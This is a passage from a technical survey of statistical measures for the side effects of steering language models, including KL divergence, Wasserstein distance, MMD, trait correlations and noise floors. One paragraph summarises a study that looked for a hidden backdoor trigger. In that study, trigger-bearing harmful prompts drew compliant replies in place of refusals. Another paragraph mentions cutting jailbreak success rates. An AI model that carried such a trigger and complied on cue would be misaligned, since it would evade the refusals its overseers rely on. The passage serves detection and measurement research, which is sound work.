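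Both limits apply only to the prompts on which the researcher measured KL. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit also allows any change at all. Over a reply of 500 tokens, 2 nats is 0.004 per token, and even the GPT-2 fine-tuning came to 6.76 nats. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule to put a limit on how much a model's reward on an old task can fall after further training. For a given KL per token, that limit also gets looser as replies get longer. The guarantee is therefore most useful for very light steering or short answers.

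### One opening word

A large output KL doesn't mean that any trait has changed. Suppose the unsteered model opens 1% of its replies with "Certainly" and the steered model opens 99% with it, while the rest of each reply has the same distribution as before. Output KL is then

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

Changing the opening word of replies can produce a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least 4.5 nats even if warmth, flattery and accuracy all stay the same. Raising the share of insulting replies from 1% to 99% also requires at least 4.5 nats. Raising the share of flattering replies from 50% to 90% requires 0.37 nats, about a twelfth as much.

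The token-by-token breakdown helps in this case because all 4.5 nats come from the first position, which a researcher can report separately. The breakdown helps less when the harmless change is spread across the whole reply, such as a switch from American to British spelling.

Opening words can also affect KL in real measurements. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes an attempt to find a hidden trigger in a model by comparing the first tokens of its replies to different sets of prompts. KL between harmless and harmful prompts was large because the model usually answered the harmful ones with "Sorry". When the harmful prompts contained the trigger, replies often began with "Sure", as they did for harmless prompts, and KL was much smaller. KL gave no reliable sign of the trigger, and although the opening words reflected a real difference between refusing and complying, KL alone could not have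 identified that difference.

Removing the target words before computing KL is one way to exclude an expected change of wording. *FishBack* (2026) does this for steering towards a concept, by dropping the tokens that express the concept and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also measures KL on an "off-target" distribution, but warns that the order of the remaining words by probability can change considerably even when KL is low, and reports the change in rank alongside KL.

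### KL on unrelated prompts

Recent steering studies often measure side effects as KL on text unrelated to the target behaviour, usually with the unsteered model as the first argument. The reasoning is that good steering should not change the model's predictions on such text. Researchers can also use this KL to compare steering vectors fairly, by adjusting each vector's strength until all of them have the same KL.

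Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used KL divergence to measure how steering changed three open models' next-token probabilities after each of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. At equal KL, the direction that best detected true answers changed the models' preference for those answers only 21 to 64% as much as the usual average-difference steering vector did. They caution that vectors with equal KL on neutral text may still disrupt other tasks to different degrees.

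*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering vectors with random directions on four models and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Each random direction produced a KL divergence within 10% of the steering vector's on prompts about the other six behaviours. The steering vectors moved the probability of the target answers an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random directions barely moved it.

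Steering can even move behaviour in opposite directions at the same KL. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) kept KL on neutral prompts between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. A vector against sycophancy raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for resisting sycophancy by 4.23. Reversing the vector, which gives about the same KL when the push is weak, lowered the score by 3.90. These three studies use KL to measure dose, which suits it because it depends little on which behaviour changed.

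*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a bound on output KL to set the steering strength. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also reports KL divided by the size of the steering effect, so that an intervention doesn't seem free of side effects merely because it is weak.

*CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) rescales a model's neurons to get as much of the target behaviour as possible while keeping KL divergence on ordinary text within a limit. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 15.50% to 1.75%, and average performance on three general benchmarks fell by 1.11 points. On a Llama 3 model, the average fell by 3.56 points, compared with 8.56 for a version without the KL limit that was about as effective against harmful requests. That version also differed in changing only some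 of the neurons, all by the same factor, so the KL limit may not explain the whole difference.

### Does KL predict lost abilities?

Wu and colleagues tested low KL as a proxy for preserved general ability by doubling the activity of different groups of 8,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B. Groups that caused a higher KL also tended to cause a larger loss of ability, though Wu and colleagues say that low KL doesn't guarantee that abilities are preserved.

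Research on fine-tuning gives mixed evidence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on a new task, such as mathematics or tool use, and measured forgetting, or how much worse the models became at other tasks. KL from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. In the small experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would keep KL lowest. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than ordinary supervised training. This suggests that the link between KL and forgetting is not just a by-product of the training method.

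*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss of performance on other tasks, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger KL lost less performance than models with a smaller KL. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, and noise in these estimates may have weakened the correlation.

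KL may be better at ruling out success than at confirming it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports attempts to steer a model from one answer to another, and none with a KL of 12 nats or more succeeded. Of the 19 attempts below 12, only 7 were counted as successes, although the scoring missed three others with correct output. The threshold of 12 is based on few attempts and may not carry over to other models or tasks.

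### KL towards a target concept

All the measures above compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, instead compare the model with the concept that the steering vector represents. They pass the vector through the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities, and get a distribution over words. They do the same with the model's activations before and after steering, then compute

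KL(before‖concept) − KL(after‖concept)

A positive difference means that steering has moved the activations closer to the concept's words. Unlike output KL, the difference has a sign, which shows the direction of movement. But it only measures movement towards one target, not side effects.

Jafari and colleagues steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, including anger, London and weddings, by adding the steering vector to the activations or rotating them towards it. Each model continued the words "I think" for 30 tokens. Two language-model judges scored how well each text expressed the concept and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied the two scores.

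In one pair of examples, they steered the larger model towards Christianity. Rotating its activations reduced KL to the concept, and the text scored 0.22. Adding the vector at a higher strength hardly changed KL, and the text scored 0.11. The model's uncertainty about the next word was similar in both cases, so KL showed a difference that uncertainty did not. However, they chose these examples to illustrate the point.

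The broader test used 1,152 combinations of model, concept, method and strength. A regression on KL, uncertainty about the next word and steering strength accounted for 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in the other's. The regression doesn't isolate KL's contribution. Steering strength alone could account for much of the result, since the text barely expresses the concept when steering is very weak and tends to become incoherent when it is very strong.

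### When the probabilities are missing

Output KL requires the same text's probability under both versions of the model. Services that offer closed models often return no probabilities, or return them only for a few of the most likely tokens. Either limit rules out the Rao-Blackwellised estimator, which needs the whole distribution at every position. The simple average needs only the probabilities of the tokens in each reply, but some services return those only for text the model has just written, not for a reply written by another version.

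The studies in this section computed KL on models with open weights. For a closed model, a researcher can still estimate trait-score KL from sampled replies, but this requires a scorer and a way to handle scores that are missing from one of the samples.

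## Which measures register a change in trait correlations

In the warmth and flattery example, steering leaves each trait as common as before but makes the two occur together more often. The table gives each measure's value for that change and, for comparison, for a simpler one in which steering raises flattery from 50% to 90% of replies and leaves it unrelated to warmth.

| Measure | Correlation rises from 0 to 0.8 | Flattery rises from 50% to 90% |
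|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one trait's rate | 0 | 0.4 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein, both traits | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KL(after‖before), both traits | 0.368 nats | 0.368 nats |
| Squared MMD, one-hot kernel | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Squared MMD, additive kernel | 0 | 0.32 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| Energy distance, straight-line | 0.094 | 0.226 |

In the first column, every measure computed on one trait at a time is zero. MMD with an additive kernel is also zero because it depends only on the marginals.

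The Wasserstein distance is 0.4 because steering removes 20 of the 25 replies that are only warm and 20 of the 25 that are only flattering. Changing one trait turns any of these into a reply with both traits or neither, so 40 of 100 replies move by one point each. The result is the same for straight-line and city-block distance (the sum of the changes on each trait).

Steering raises the probability that a reply has both traits from 0.25 to 0.45, and does the same for replies with neither. It lowers the probability of each of the other two combinations from 0.25 to 0.05. KL(after‖before) is the log ratio of the new probability to the old, averaged over steered replies. Since 90% of those replies have both traits or neither, it equals 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.368. KL(before‖after) is 0.511.

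Wasserstein, KL and one-hot MMD each give the same value in both columns. In both, two of the four combinations grow from 25 replies to 45 and the other two shrink from 25 to 5. KL and one-hot MMD don't depend on which two grow. Wasserstein does in general, but here 40 replies move by one point whichever two grow.

With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD for the change in correlation is about a quarter of that for the change in flattery at bandwidth 1, and only 1% of it at bandwidth 5. The squared MMD is 0.16 × (1 − a)² for the change in correlation and 0.16 × (1 − a²) for the change in flattery, where a is the similarity of two scores one point apart (0.61 at bandwidth 1 and 0.98 at bandwidth 5). Each combination that grows in the first column lies next to both of those that shrink, so with a wide kernel the gains and losses largely cancel.

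### How large a mean shift is a correlation worth?

Trait scores often have more than two levels, so this example uses two traits that each follow a standard normal distribution. Steering raises their correlation from 0 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The distances have different units, but we can convert each one to the shift in one trait's mean that would give the same value.

The change in correlation gives a KL(after‖before) of −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.511 nats. A mean shift of δ standard deviations gives δ²/2, which equals 0.511 when δ is about 1.01.

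The order-2 Wasserstein distance can be computed from the changes in standard deviation along two diagonal directions. Before steering, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Afterwards, it is √1.8 = 1.342 along the direction in which both traits rise, and √0.2 = 0.447 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The squared distance is the sum of the squared changes, 0.342² + 0.553² = 0.422, so the distance is 0.65. A mean shift of δ gives a distance of exactly δ.

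For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the average similarity between two independent outputs is

σ² / √( (σ² + v₁)(σ² + v₂) )

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the difference between the outputs along the same two diagonals. At bandwidth 1, this gives:

- 1/√(3 × 3) = 0.333 for two unsteered outputs
- 1/√(4.6 × 1.4) = 0.394 for two steered outputs
- 1/√(3.8 × 2.2) = 0.346 for one of each

The squared MMD is 0.333 + 0.394 − 2 × 0.346, or about 0.036. A mean shift of δ gives a squared MMD of ⅔ × (1 − exp(−δ²/6)), which reaches 0.036 when δ is 0.57. At bandwidth 5, the same calculation gives a shift of only 0.15.

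| Measure | Value for correlation 0 to 0.8 | Equivalent mean shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Any single-trait measure | 0 | 0 |
| KL(after‖before) | 0.511 nats | 1.01 |
| KL(before‖after) | 1.267 nats | 1.59 |
| Order-2 Wasserstein | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | 0.036 | 0.57 |
| Energy distance | 0.050 | 0.33 |
| Squared MMD, bandwidth 5 | 0.0008 | 0.15 |

If the correlation changes from 0 to a small r, the equivalent mean shift is about r for KL, 0.71r for order-2 Wasserstein and r/√(σ² + 2) for MMD with bandwidth σ. The choice of bandwidth can therefore matter more than the choice between MMD and Wasserstein. As the correlation becomes nearly perfect, KL grows without limit because the steered outputs concentrate on a line where unsteered outputs almost never fall, while the Wasserstein distance levels off at 1.08.

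These figures assume that steering changes only the correlation. Steering usually moves its target trait as well, and the larger change can hide the smaller one. Suppose steering raises one trait by 2 standard deviations and also raises the correlation from 0 to 0.8. The joint order-2 Wasserstein distance is then √(4 + 0.422) = 2.10, only 5% more than the 2 that the mean shift gives alone. KL(after‖before) rises by about a quarter, from 2 nats to 2.51. Subtracting each table's own trait means first removes the mean shift and leaves a Wasserstein distance of 0.65.

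### Separating marginals from dependence in KL

KL makes it possible to separate the two kinds of change by calculation. For each combination of scores, divide its probability by the product of the marginal probabilities. This ratio, R, is 1 everywhere if the traits are independent. Then

KL(after‖before) = sum of the KLs between marginals + average of ln(R after / R before)

where the average is over steered outputs. For continuous scores, R is the density of the copula, the joint distribution that remains after one replaces each score with its rank within its own trait.

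In the warmth and flattery example, the marginal terms are zero and R before steering is 1. After steering, R is 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for replies with both traits or neither, and 0.2 for replies with only one. All 0.368 nats therefore come from the dependence term. When the unsteered traits are independent, as here, this term is the mutual information between the steered traits, a standard measure of how much knowing one trait reduces uncertainty about the other.

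Splitting the joint KL into marginal KLs and a dependence term can mislead when the unsteered traits are already correlated. Suppose two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.8 both before and after steering, and steering raises both means by one standard deviation. Each marginal KL is 0.5, but the joint KL is only 0.556, because unsteered outputs that are high on one trait are usually high on the other. The dependence term is the joint KL minus the sum of the marginal KLs, so it is −0.444 even though the correlation hasn't changed.

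Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, use a split that avoids this. They study simulated survey answers, but the same identity works for steering. The researcher reweights whole rows of the unsteered table until its marginals match those of the steered table, changing the profile as little as possible in KL. Then

KL(after‖before) = KL(after‖reweighted) + KL(reweighted‖before)

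and neither term can be negative. The first measures the change in dependence, and the second measures the change in marginals. In the example with raised means, reweighting reproduces the steered profile exactly, so the dependence part is 0 and the marginal part is 0.556. The method needs an unsteered table that covers the scores steering produces. If no unsteered reply scores 5 for flattery, no reweighting can create one.

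### Weather forecasters and the energy score

Forecasters have argued for over a decade about how well the energy distance detects wrong correlations. Their version is the energy score, which rates a forecast distribution against what actually happened:

energy score = average distance from forecast draws to the observation − ½ × average distance between two forecast draws

A lower energy score is better. Averaged over many observations, a wrong forecast scores higher than a perfect one by half the energy distance between the forecast and the true distribution, so findings about the score also apply to the distance.

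Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, tested forecasts of two normally distributed quantities, such as the two components of wind speed. If the quantities are perfectly correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent, the expected score is only about 7% worse than a perfect forecast's. If the true correlation is 0.8, getting it wrong worsens the score by less than 4% at most, and forecasting 0.4 worsens it by less than 2%. Errors in the mean have a much larger effect. The score rises up to twentyfold in their plots, although these include mean errors of as much as 15 standard deviations. For a fairer comparison, suppose the two quantities are independent. By the same formula, getting one mean wrong by one standard deviation worsens the score by 24%, and wrongly forecasting a correlation of 0.8 worsens it by 2.8%.

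Those percentages look small partly because of how the energy score works. Even a perfect forecast has a positive score when the outcome is uncertain, and the percentages compare the penalty with a total that includes this fixed amount. The energy distance excludes it, so the distance should be judged by whether it can be distinguished from the noise.

Ziel and Berk (2019) argue in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that a score's sensitivity is a poor indicator of its power to tell forecasts apart. They compare scores by testing whether the difference between two forecasts' average scores is significant. In their simulations, the energy score did comparably well at detecting errors, including errors in dependence. But *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), which compared four scores on financial data, found that the energy score generally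 discriminated less well than the others. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) still describes the question as under discussion and recommends adding other metrics.

One alternative is the variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) proposed in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. It looks at the gaps between pairs of quantities. Adapted to steering, the comparison for traits i and j is

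( average |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ before − average |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ after )²

added up over all pairs, with p usually 0.5 or 1. In the warmth and flattery example, the two scores differ in 50% of replies before steering and 10% afterwards, so the result is 0.4² = 0.16 for that pair. In the normal example with p = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 counts as much as a mean shift of 1.56 standard deviations, more than with KL(after‖before). The 2021 study found the lowest error rate with p = 0.5.

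The variogram comparison is zero if steering raises every trait by the same amount, because the gaps between traits don't change. It also needs traits on a common scale, since the gap between a warmth rating and a word count is meaningless. It can complement a measure of the marginals but not replace one. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) points out that the variogram score is itself a kernel score, so a researcher using MMD who cares about dependence can choose a kernel that emphasises it.

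Ziel and Berk propose scoring the copula instead. They convert each quantity to its rank, apply the energy score to the ranks, and multiply the result by a separate score for the marginals. This distinguished very strongly between models with correct and incorrect dependence. For steering, one could rank each trait within its own table and compute the energy distance between the two sets of ranks. Shifting or stretching a trait's scores then doesn't affect the distance, as long as their order stays the same. This is fully guaranteed only for continuous scores. With ratings from 1 to 4, many outputs tie, and the result depends on how the researcher breaks the ties.

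### Comparing correlation matrices directly

The most direct approach is to compute the correlation between every pair of traits before and after steering, then compare the two correlation matrices. Unlike a joint distance, this shows which pair changed and in which direction, and a large shift in the target trait's mean doesn't hide the change.

Correlations still depend partly on the marginals. If warmth appears in 50% of replies and flattery in only 10%, their correlation can be at most 0.33, which happens when every flattering reply is also warm. Steering can therefore lower a trait's correlations just by making the trait rarer. The odds ratio doesn't have this problem, for traits that are either present or absent. It is the number of replies with both traits times the number with neither, divided by the product of the two counts of replies with only one trait. In the original example,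 the odds ratio after steering is (45 × 45)/(5 × 5) = 81. If further steering cut flattery to 10% of replies and kept the odds ratio at 81, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.32. The reweighting split of KL would count that whole change as marginal. If steering pushes a trait to 0% or 100% of replies, its correlations are undefined.

The correlation matrix also misses patterns that involve three or more traits. In the earlier example where replies end up with exactly two of three traits or none, the matrix doesn't change. The joint distances do register the shift, with order-1 Wasserstein at 0.5, KL(after‖before) at ln 2 = 0.69 nats and one-hot squared MMD at 0.125.

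With many traits, researchers usually reduce the comparison of matrices to a single number, which brings back some of the problems of a joint distance. One option is to correlate the entries of one matrix with those of the other. This correlation shows whether the same pairs of traits have relatively high or low correlations in both, but it would still be 1 if every entry in one matrix were half the matching entry in the other. Another option is the root mean square error (RMSE) between matching entries, which does depend on their size, so the two measures can favour different methods.

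### A survey with a split verdict

This happened in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), the fullest comparison of marginals and correlations for steered models. The researchers tried to make Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions like ten demographic groups, including Germans, conservatives and women. They compared two methods, prompts such as an instruction to answer as "a person with a conservative or politically right-wing view", and OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the same model, each trained on posts from a matching Reddit forum. They sampled 500 answers per question for each group.

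The comparison of marginals used the order-1 Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, or total variation for questions without ordered answers. Fine-tuning brought the answers closer to people's than prompting did for all but two groups. The average distance across demographic categories was 0.198 for fine-tuning and 0.219 for prompting. Prompting also made the answers too uniform, while fine-tuning often made them more varied than people's.

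To compare correlations, Williams and colleagues dropped the 18 unordered questions and averaged each group's answers to the remaining 175. They then correlated every pair of questions across the ten group averages and compared the resulting matrix with the human one. They repeated this with the questions merged into 12 topics.

| | Match in pattern, questions | RMSE, questions | Match in pattern, topics | RMSE, topics |
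|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

On individual questions, prompting matched the human pattern better, but fine-tuning came closer in magnitude. On topics, prompting was better in both pattern and magnitude. Both methods fell far short of the near-perfect agreement between two random halves of the survey respondents. Ranking the methods by marginals alone would have put fine-tuning first and would not have shown how badly both did on correlations.

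The shuffled baseline is a little too easy to beat on RMSE. Shuffling each question's ten averages destroys any real relationship, but with only ten values, chance still produces correlations of about ±0.33. A model whose correlations were all zero would avoid this added error and score √(0.849² − 1/9), or about 0.78, instead of the shuffled baseline's 0.849. Both steering methods also beat 0.78, though by a smaller margin.

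The bigger limitation is that these correlations are computed from group averages, not individual outputs. They can show whether groups that value religion more also trust institutions more, but not whether a simulated German who values religion is likelier to trust institutions than one who values it less. The design can't measure correlations within a group because the model answered each question in a separate prompt. Williams and colleagues suggest having the model answer whole questionnaires, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones. The confidence intervals, mostly about 0.01 either side for the question-level results, reflect only randomness in the model's answers and don't account for the choice of ten groups, some of which overlap.

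### Personality traits under steering

*The Illusion of Debiasing*, the personality study mentioned earlier, is closer to a profile in one respect, because each simulated person completes an entire 100-item questionnaire. The questionnaire covers the six traits of the HEXACO model, which adds honesty-humility to five traits similar to the Big Five. The prompts set each trait to high, low or unspecified, so the correlations are calculated across a deliberately varied set of personas, and each partly reflects how the model responds to the prompts.

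The study compares the 15 correlations between traits in each model with those in people in three ways, which don't all rank the same model closest to people. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the human pattern most closely, at 0.432, and had the smallest Frobenius distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between entries), at 0.882. GPT-4o-mini had the highest sign agreement with people, at 69.1% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pattern had almost nothing in common with the human one, and its Frobenius distance was the largest, at 1.127.

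The human baseline, which compares groups of only 100 people, gave a distance of 0.820 and a sign agreement of 71.9%. With groups that small, sampling error alone would produce a distance of roughly 0.8 if the true correlations were modest. DeepSeek's distance of 0.882 is therefore close to what sampling error would produce, and a larger human sample might reveal a difference that is undetectable here.

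*The Illusion of Debiasing* also measures what happens to the other five traits when a prompt moves one. It divides each side effect by the change in the target trait and compares the result with the corresponding slope in data from 25,914 people. The average error was larger when prompts raised a trait than when they lowered it: 0.69 versus 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.87 versus 0.51 for Llama, and 0.37 versus 0.30 for DeepSeek. The direction of the side effects also changed. For prompts that lowered a trait, the cosine similarity with the human slopes was about 0.55 in all three models. For prompts that raised one, it was −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.11 for DeepSeek and about zero for Llama. A single matrix that pools high and low prompts would average over this difference.

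Blas and colleagues looked for human-like relationships between traits when steering by activations. Psychologists often group the Big Five into two broader factors, because agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. This grouping predicts whether the correlation should be positive or negative for four pairs of traits, which the team checked in 13 models. The predictions held in 24 of 52 cases (46.15%), and no model fitted all four. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions, as predicted, in only one.

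A pair of traits counted as a match only if it showed the right sign in four separate experiments, one for each combination of target trait and steering direction. If the signs were independent coin tosses, only 1 pair in 16 would pass on average.

The study's measure of "leakage" is harder to interpret. Its formula averages correlations, which don't depend on how far a trait moves. If the target rises steadily from 1 to 5 while another trait rises steadily from 3.00 to 3.04, their correlation is 1. Yet Blas and colleagues describe leakage as the average movement of the other traits for each unit of movement in the target, and report values such as 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B.

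They also kept only trends that were roughly linear in the steering strength (R² of at least 0.75), which means any two of those trends have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value. A leakage of 0.4 therefore implies that some trait moved one way when the target rose and didn't reverse when it fell, so positive and negative correlations partly cancelled. The slopes in *The Illusion of Debiasing* are a better measure of how much the other traits move.

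### Improving joint structure

Recent work on simulated surveys suggests that the correlations between a model's answers can be made more realistic, but not by correcting the marginals (the distribution of answers to each question). In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. In one survey of 14 questions, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.73 times as strongly correlated in Qwen3.8-27B's answers as in people's, and 4.65 times as strongly in GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adjusting Qwen's answers to match the overall human marginals lowered its ratio only to 1.54.

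Their main measure is the Frobenius distance between the simulated and human correlations, and they also report an energy distance within each party. After they adjusted marginals separately for each party, Qwen's correlation error was 1.65, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. Raising the sampling temperature reduced Qwen's error to 1.48, but this apparent improvement came with much less consistent answers when the simulated people were asked the same question twice. Their test-retest reliability was only 34% of the human level. Independent noise pulls every correlation towards zero, which lowers the error when the original correlations were too strong.

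Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person a stable level of political engagement, a set of values and some departures from the party line. To rule out gains from noise, they compared methods at 90% of human reliability. The correlation error was 1.65 for their method and 2.15 for the best alternative. Their method also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of open model and survey, though it never reached the level of agreement between human samples. The error rose to 2.10 when the personas were given irrelevant details such as hobbies instead, so longer prompts don't explain the result.

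Anyone measuring steering should check how much outputs vary between repeated samples of the same prompt before interpreting a weaker correlation as a cleaner separation of traits.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on individual answers, to learn how common each answer is, and another on complete questionnaires, to learn which answers the same person gives. They then reweighted the second model's questionnaires to match the first model's marginals. They tested this combined method with Qwen3.5-9B on new groups of questions from the European Social Survey. On individual questions, the combined method and single-answer training both had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.024 from people's answers. On combinations of related answers, the divergence was 0.021 for the combined method and 0.037 for single-answer training. With only 1,000 respondents to train on, the two methods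 again tied on individual questions, at 0.054, and the combined method roughly halved the divergence on combinations, from 0.042 to 0.022.

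## How many samples each measure needs

The noise floor, the distance measured between two samples from the same unsteered model, falls as the samples get larger. In the earlier five-point example, where each score is equally common before steering, two unsteered samples of 100 outputs each are on average about 0.20 points apart in order-1 Wasserstein distance. Method A, which turned every 1 into a 2, also moved the distribution by 0.20 points, so a study with 100 outputs per sample could easily miss that shift. With 1,000 outputs per sample, the floor falls to about 0.06 points.

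### Estimating the noise floor

The most direct way to estimate the floor is to sample the unsteered model twice, with the same prompts and as many outputs as in the real comparison, and measure the distance between the two batches. Repeating this shows how much the floor varies. A researcher with only one unsteered batch can split it at random many times, but splitting 400 outputs in half gives the floor for samples of 200, which is higher than the floor for samples of 400. For most single-trait distances, dividing by √2 corrects this. For a joint Wasserstein distance over many traits, the floor falls more slowly with sample size, so dividing by √2 corrects too much.

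Permuting the "before" and "after" labels also gives a floor, which suits a test of whether steering had any effect. If steering moved the outputs far, this floor can be too high, because the pooled outputs are more spread out than either sample. The floor from two unsteered batches can be too low if steering makes the outputs more varied. You can check for this by also measuring the distance between two steered batches.

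A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the distance by bootstrapping over prompts. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement, recomputing the distance from all the outputs before and after steering for each prompt drawn, and repeating the process many times. Resampling adds noise, which tends to make the recomputed distances higher than the original, so their spread is more useful than their average.

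Subtracting the noise floor from a measured distance works reasonably well for squared MMD, because sampling noise adds a roughly constant amount. The same subtraction overcorrects the Wasserstein distance on a single trait if steering raises scores all along the scale. The distance is then close to the difference in means, which sampling error lowers as often as it raises.

### Outputs from the same prompt

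The tables in the side-effects study by Ong and colleagues have 384 rows, but they come from only 96 prompts. Whether those rows count as 384 pieces of evidence depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Suppose a trait has a standard deviation of 1, and half of its variance comes from differences between prompts. Two unsteered batches then differ in their means by a typical amount (the standard error) that depends on the prompts:

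| How the two batches are drawn | Standard error of the difference in means |
|---|---|
| Same 96 prompts, four outputs each | 0.051 |
| 384 unrelated prompts in each batch | 0.072 |
| Two different sets of 96 prompts, four outputs each | 0.114 |

When both batches use the same prompts, differences between prompts don't add noise, so the noise is lower than the usual formula for independent outputs gives. With different prompts in each batch, the noise is higher, and 384 rows give only as much information as about 154 independent ones. Estimating the noise floor by putting half the prompts in each group therefore sets it too high for a comparison that uses the same prompts in both batches. Splitting each prompt's outputs between the two groups avoids this.

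For a claim about prompts outside the set, adding prompts helps more than sampling more outputs from the same prompts, because the extra outputs don't show how steering affects untested prompts. Suppose steering raises the trait by one standard deviation on half of all possible prompts and has no effect on the rest. With 96 prompts and four outputs each, the estimated average effect has a standard error of 0.072. Sampling ten times as many outputs per prompt reduces that to 0.054, while using ten times as many prompts reduces it to 0.023.

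### Why a joint Wasserstein distance needs so many outputs

With more traits, a sample resembles the distribution it came from less closely. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved how quickly the distance between the two shrinks as the number of outputs, n, grows. For order 1, and scores without extreme outliers, the rates are:

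| Traits | Error shrinks at least as fast as | Outputs needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) × log n | slightly more than 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| 67 | n^(−1/67) | about 10²⁰ times |

The rate can't be better in general. For example, if scores are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions, one per trait, we can divide it into n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). A sample of n outputs leaves more than a third of the small cubes empty. Probability in an empty cube has to be moved about n^(−1/d) to reach the nearest output, and with many traits this distance hardly shrinks as n grows. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the limit applies to any set of n points, so choosing the outputs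 deliberately would not improve the rate.

These rates are for continuous scores. For discrete scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, Weed and Bach show that the order-1 error shrinks as n^(−1/2) regardless of the number of traits. If there are m possible rows and no two are more than 1 apart, the average error is at most 12√(m/n). Five traits on five-point scales allow 3,125 rows, so this bound falls below 1, the largest possible distance, only when n passes 450,000.

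The bound is loose, but the noise is still large. If all 3,125 score combinations were equally common, only about 24% of the outputs in one unsteered sample of 1,000 could be paired with an output with identical scores in another such sample. The other 76% would have to move by at least one point, so the noise floor would be at least 0.76 points, compared with 0.06 for a single trait. Real scores are concentrated in fewer combinations, which lowers the floor.

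The number of traits also matters less if the scores lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Weed and Bach show that the error then shrinks at the rate for that lower dimension until n is very large. If 67 traits mostly reflected three underlying patterns, the error would at first shrink roughly as n^(−1/3). But the data from Ong and colleagues don't look like this, since the leading pattern in unsteered outputs accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Independent errors by the judge also spread the scores out in every direction.

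### Faster rates and weaker signals

Gretton and colleagues showed that the error in MMD shrinks as n^(−1/2) for any number of traits, where n is the number of outputs in each sample. With a Gaussian kernel and self-pairs included, the typical MMD between two samples from the same model is at most √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 100 outputs per sample and 0.045 for 1,000.

The entropy-regularised Wasserstein distance has the same rate. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved this for the version that subtracts each distribution's cost to itself, though the error also depends on the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty brings the measure closer to the true Wasserstein distance but makes it noisier. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives a bound proportional to

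(1 + λ^(−d′/2)) × n^(−1/2)

where λ is the penalty and d′ is the number of traits, rounded down to an even number. The scores are scaled so that no two rows are more than 1 apart. With five traits, halving a small penalty makes the bound about four times as large. With 67 traits, it makes the bound more than eight billion times as large. Actual errors may be far below the bound, but a researcher can't assume that a weak penalty removes the sampling problem.

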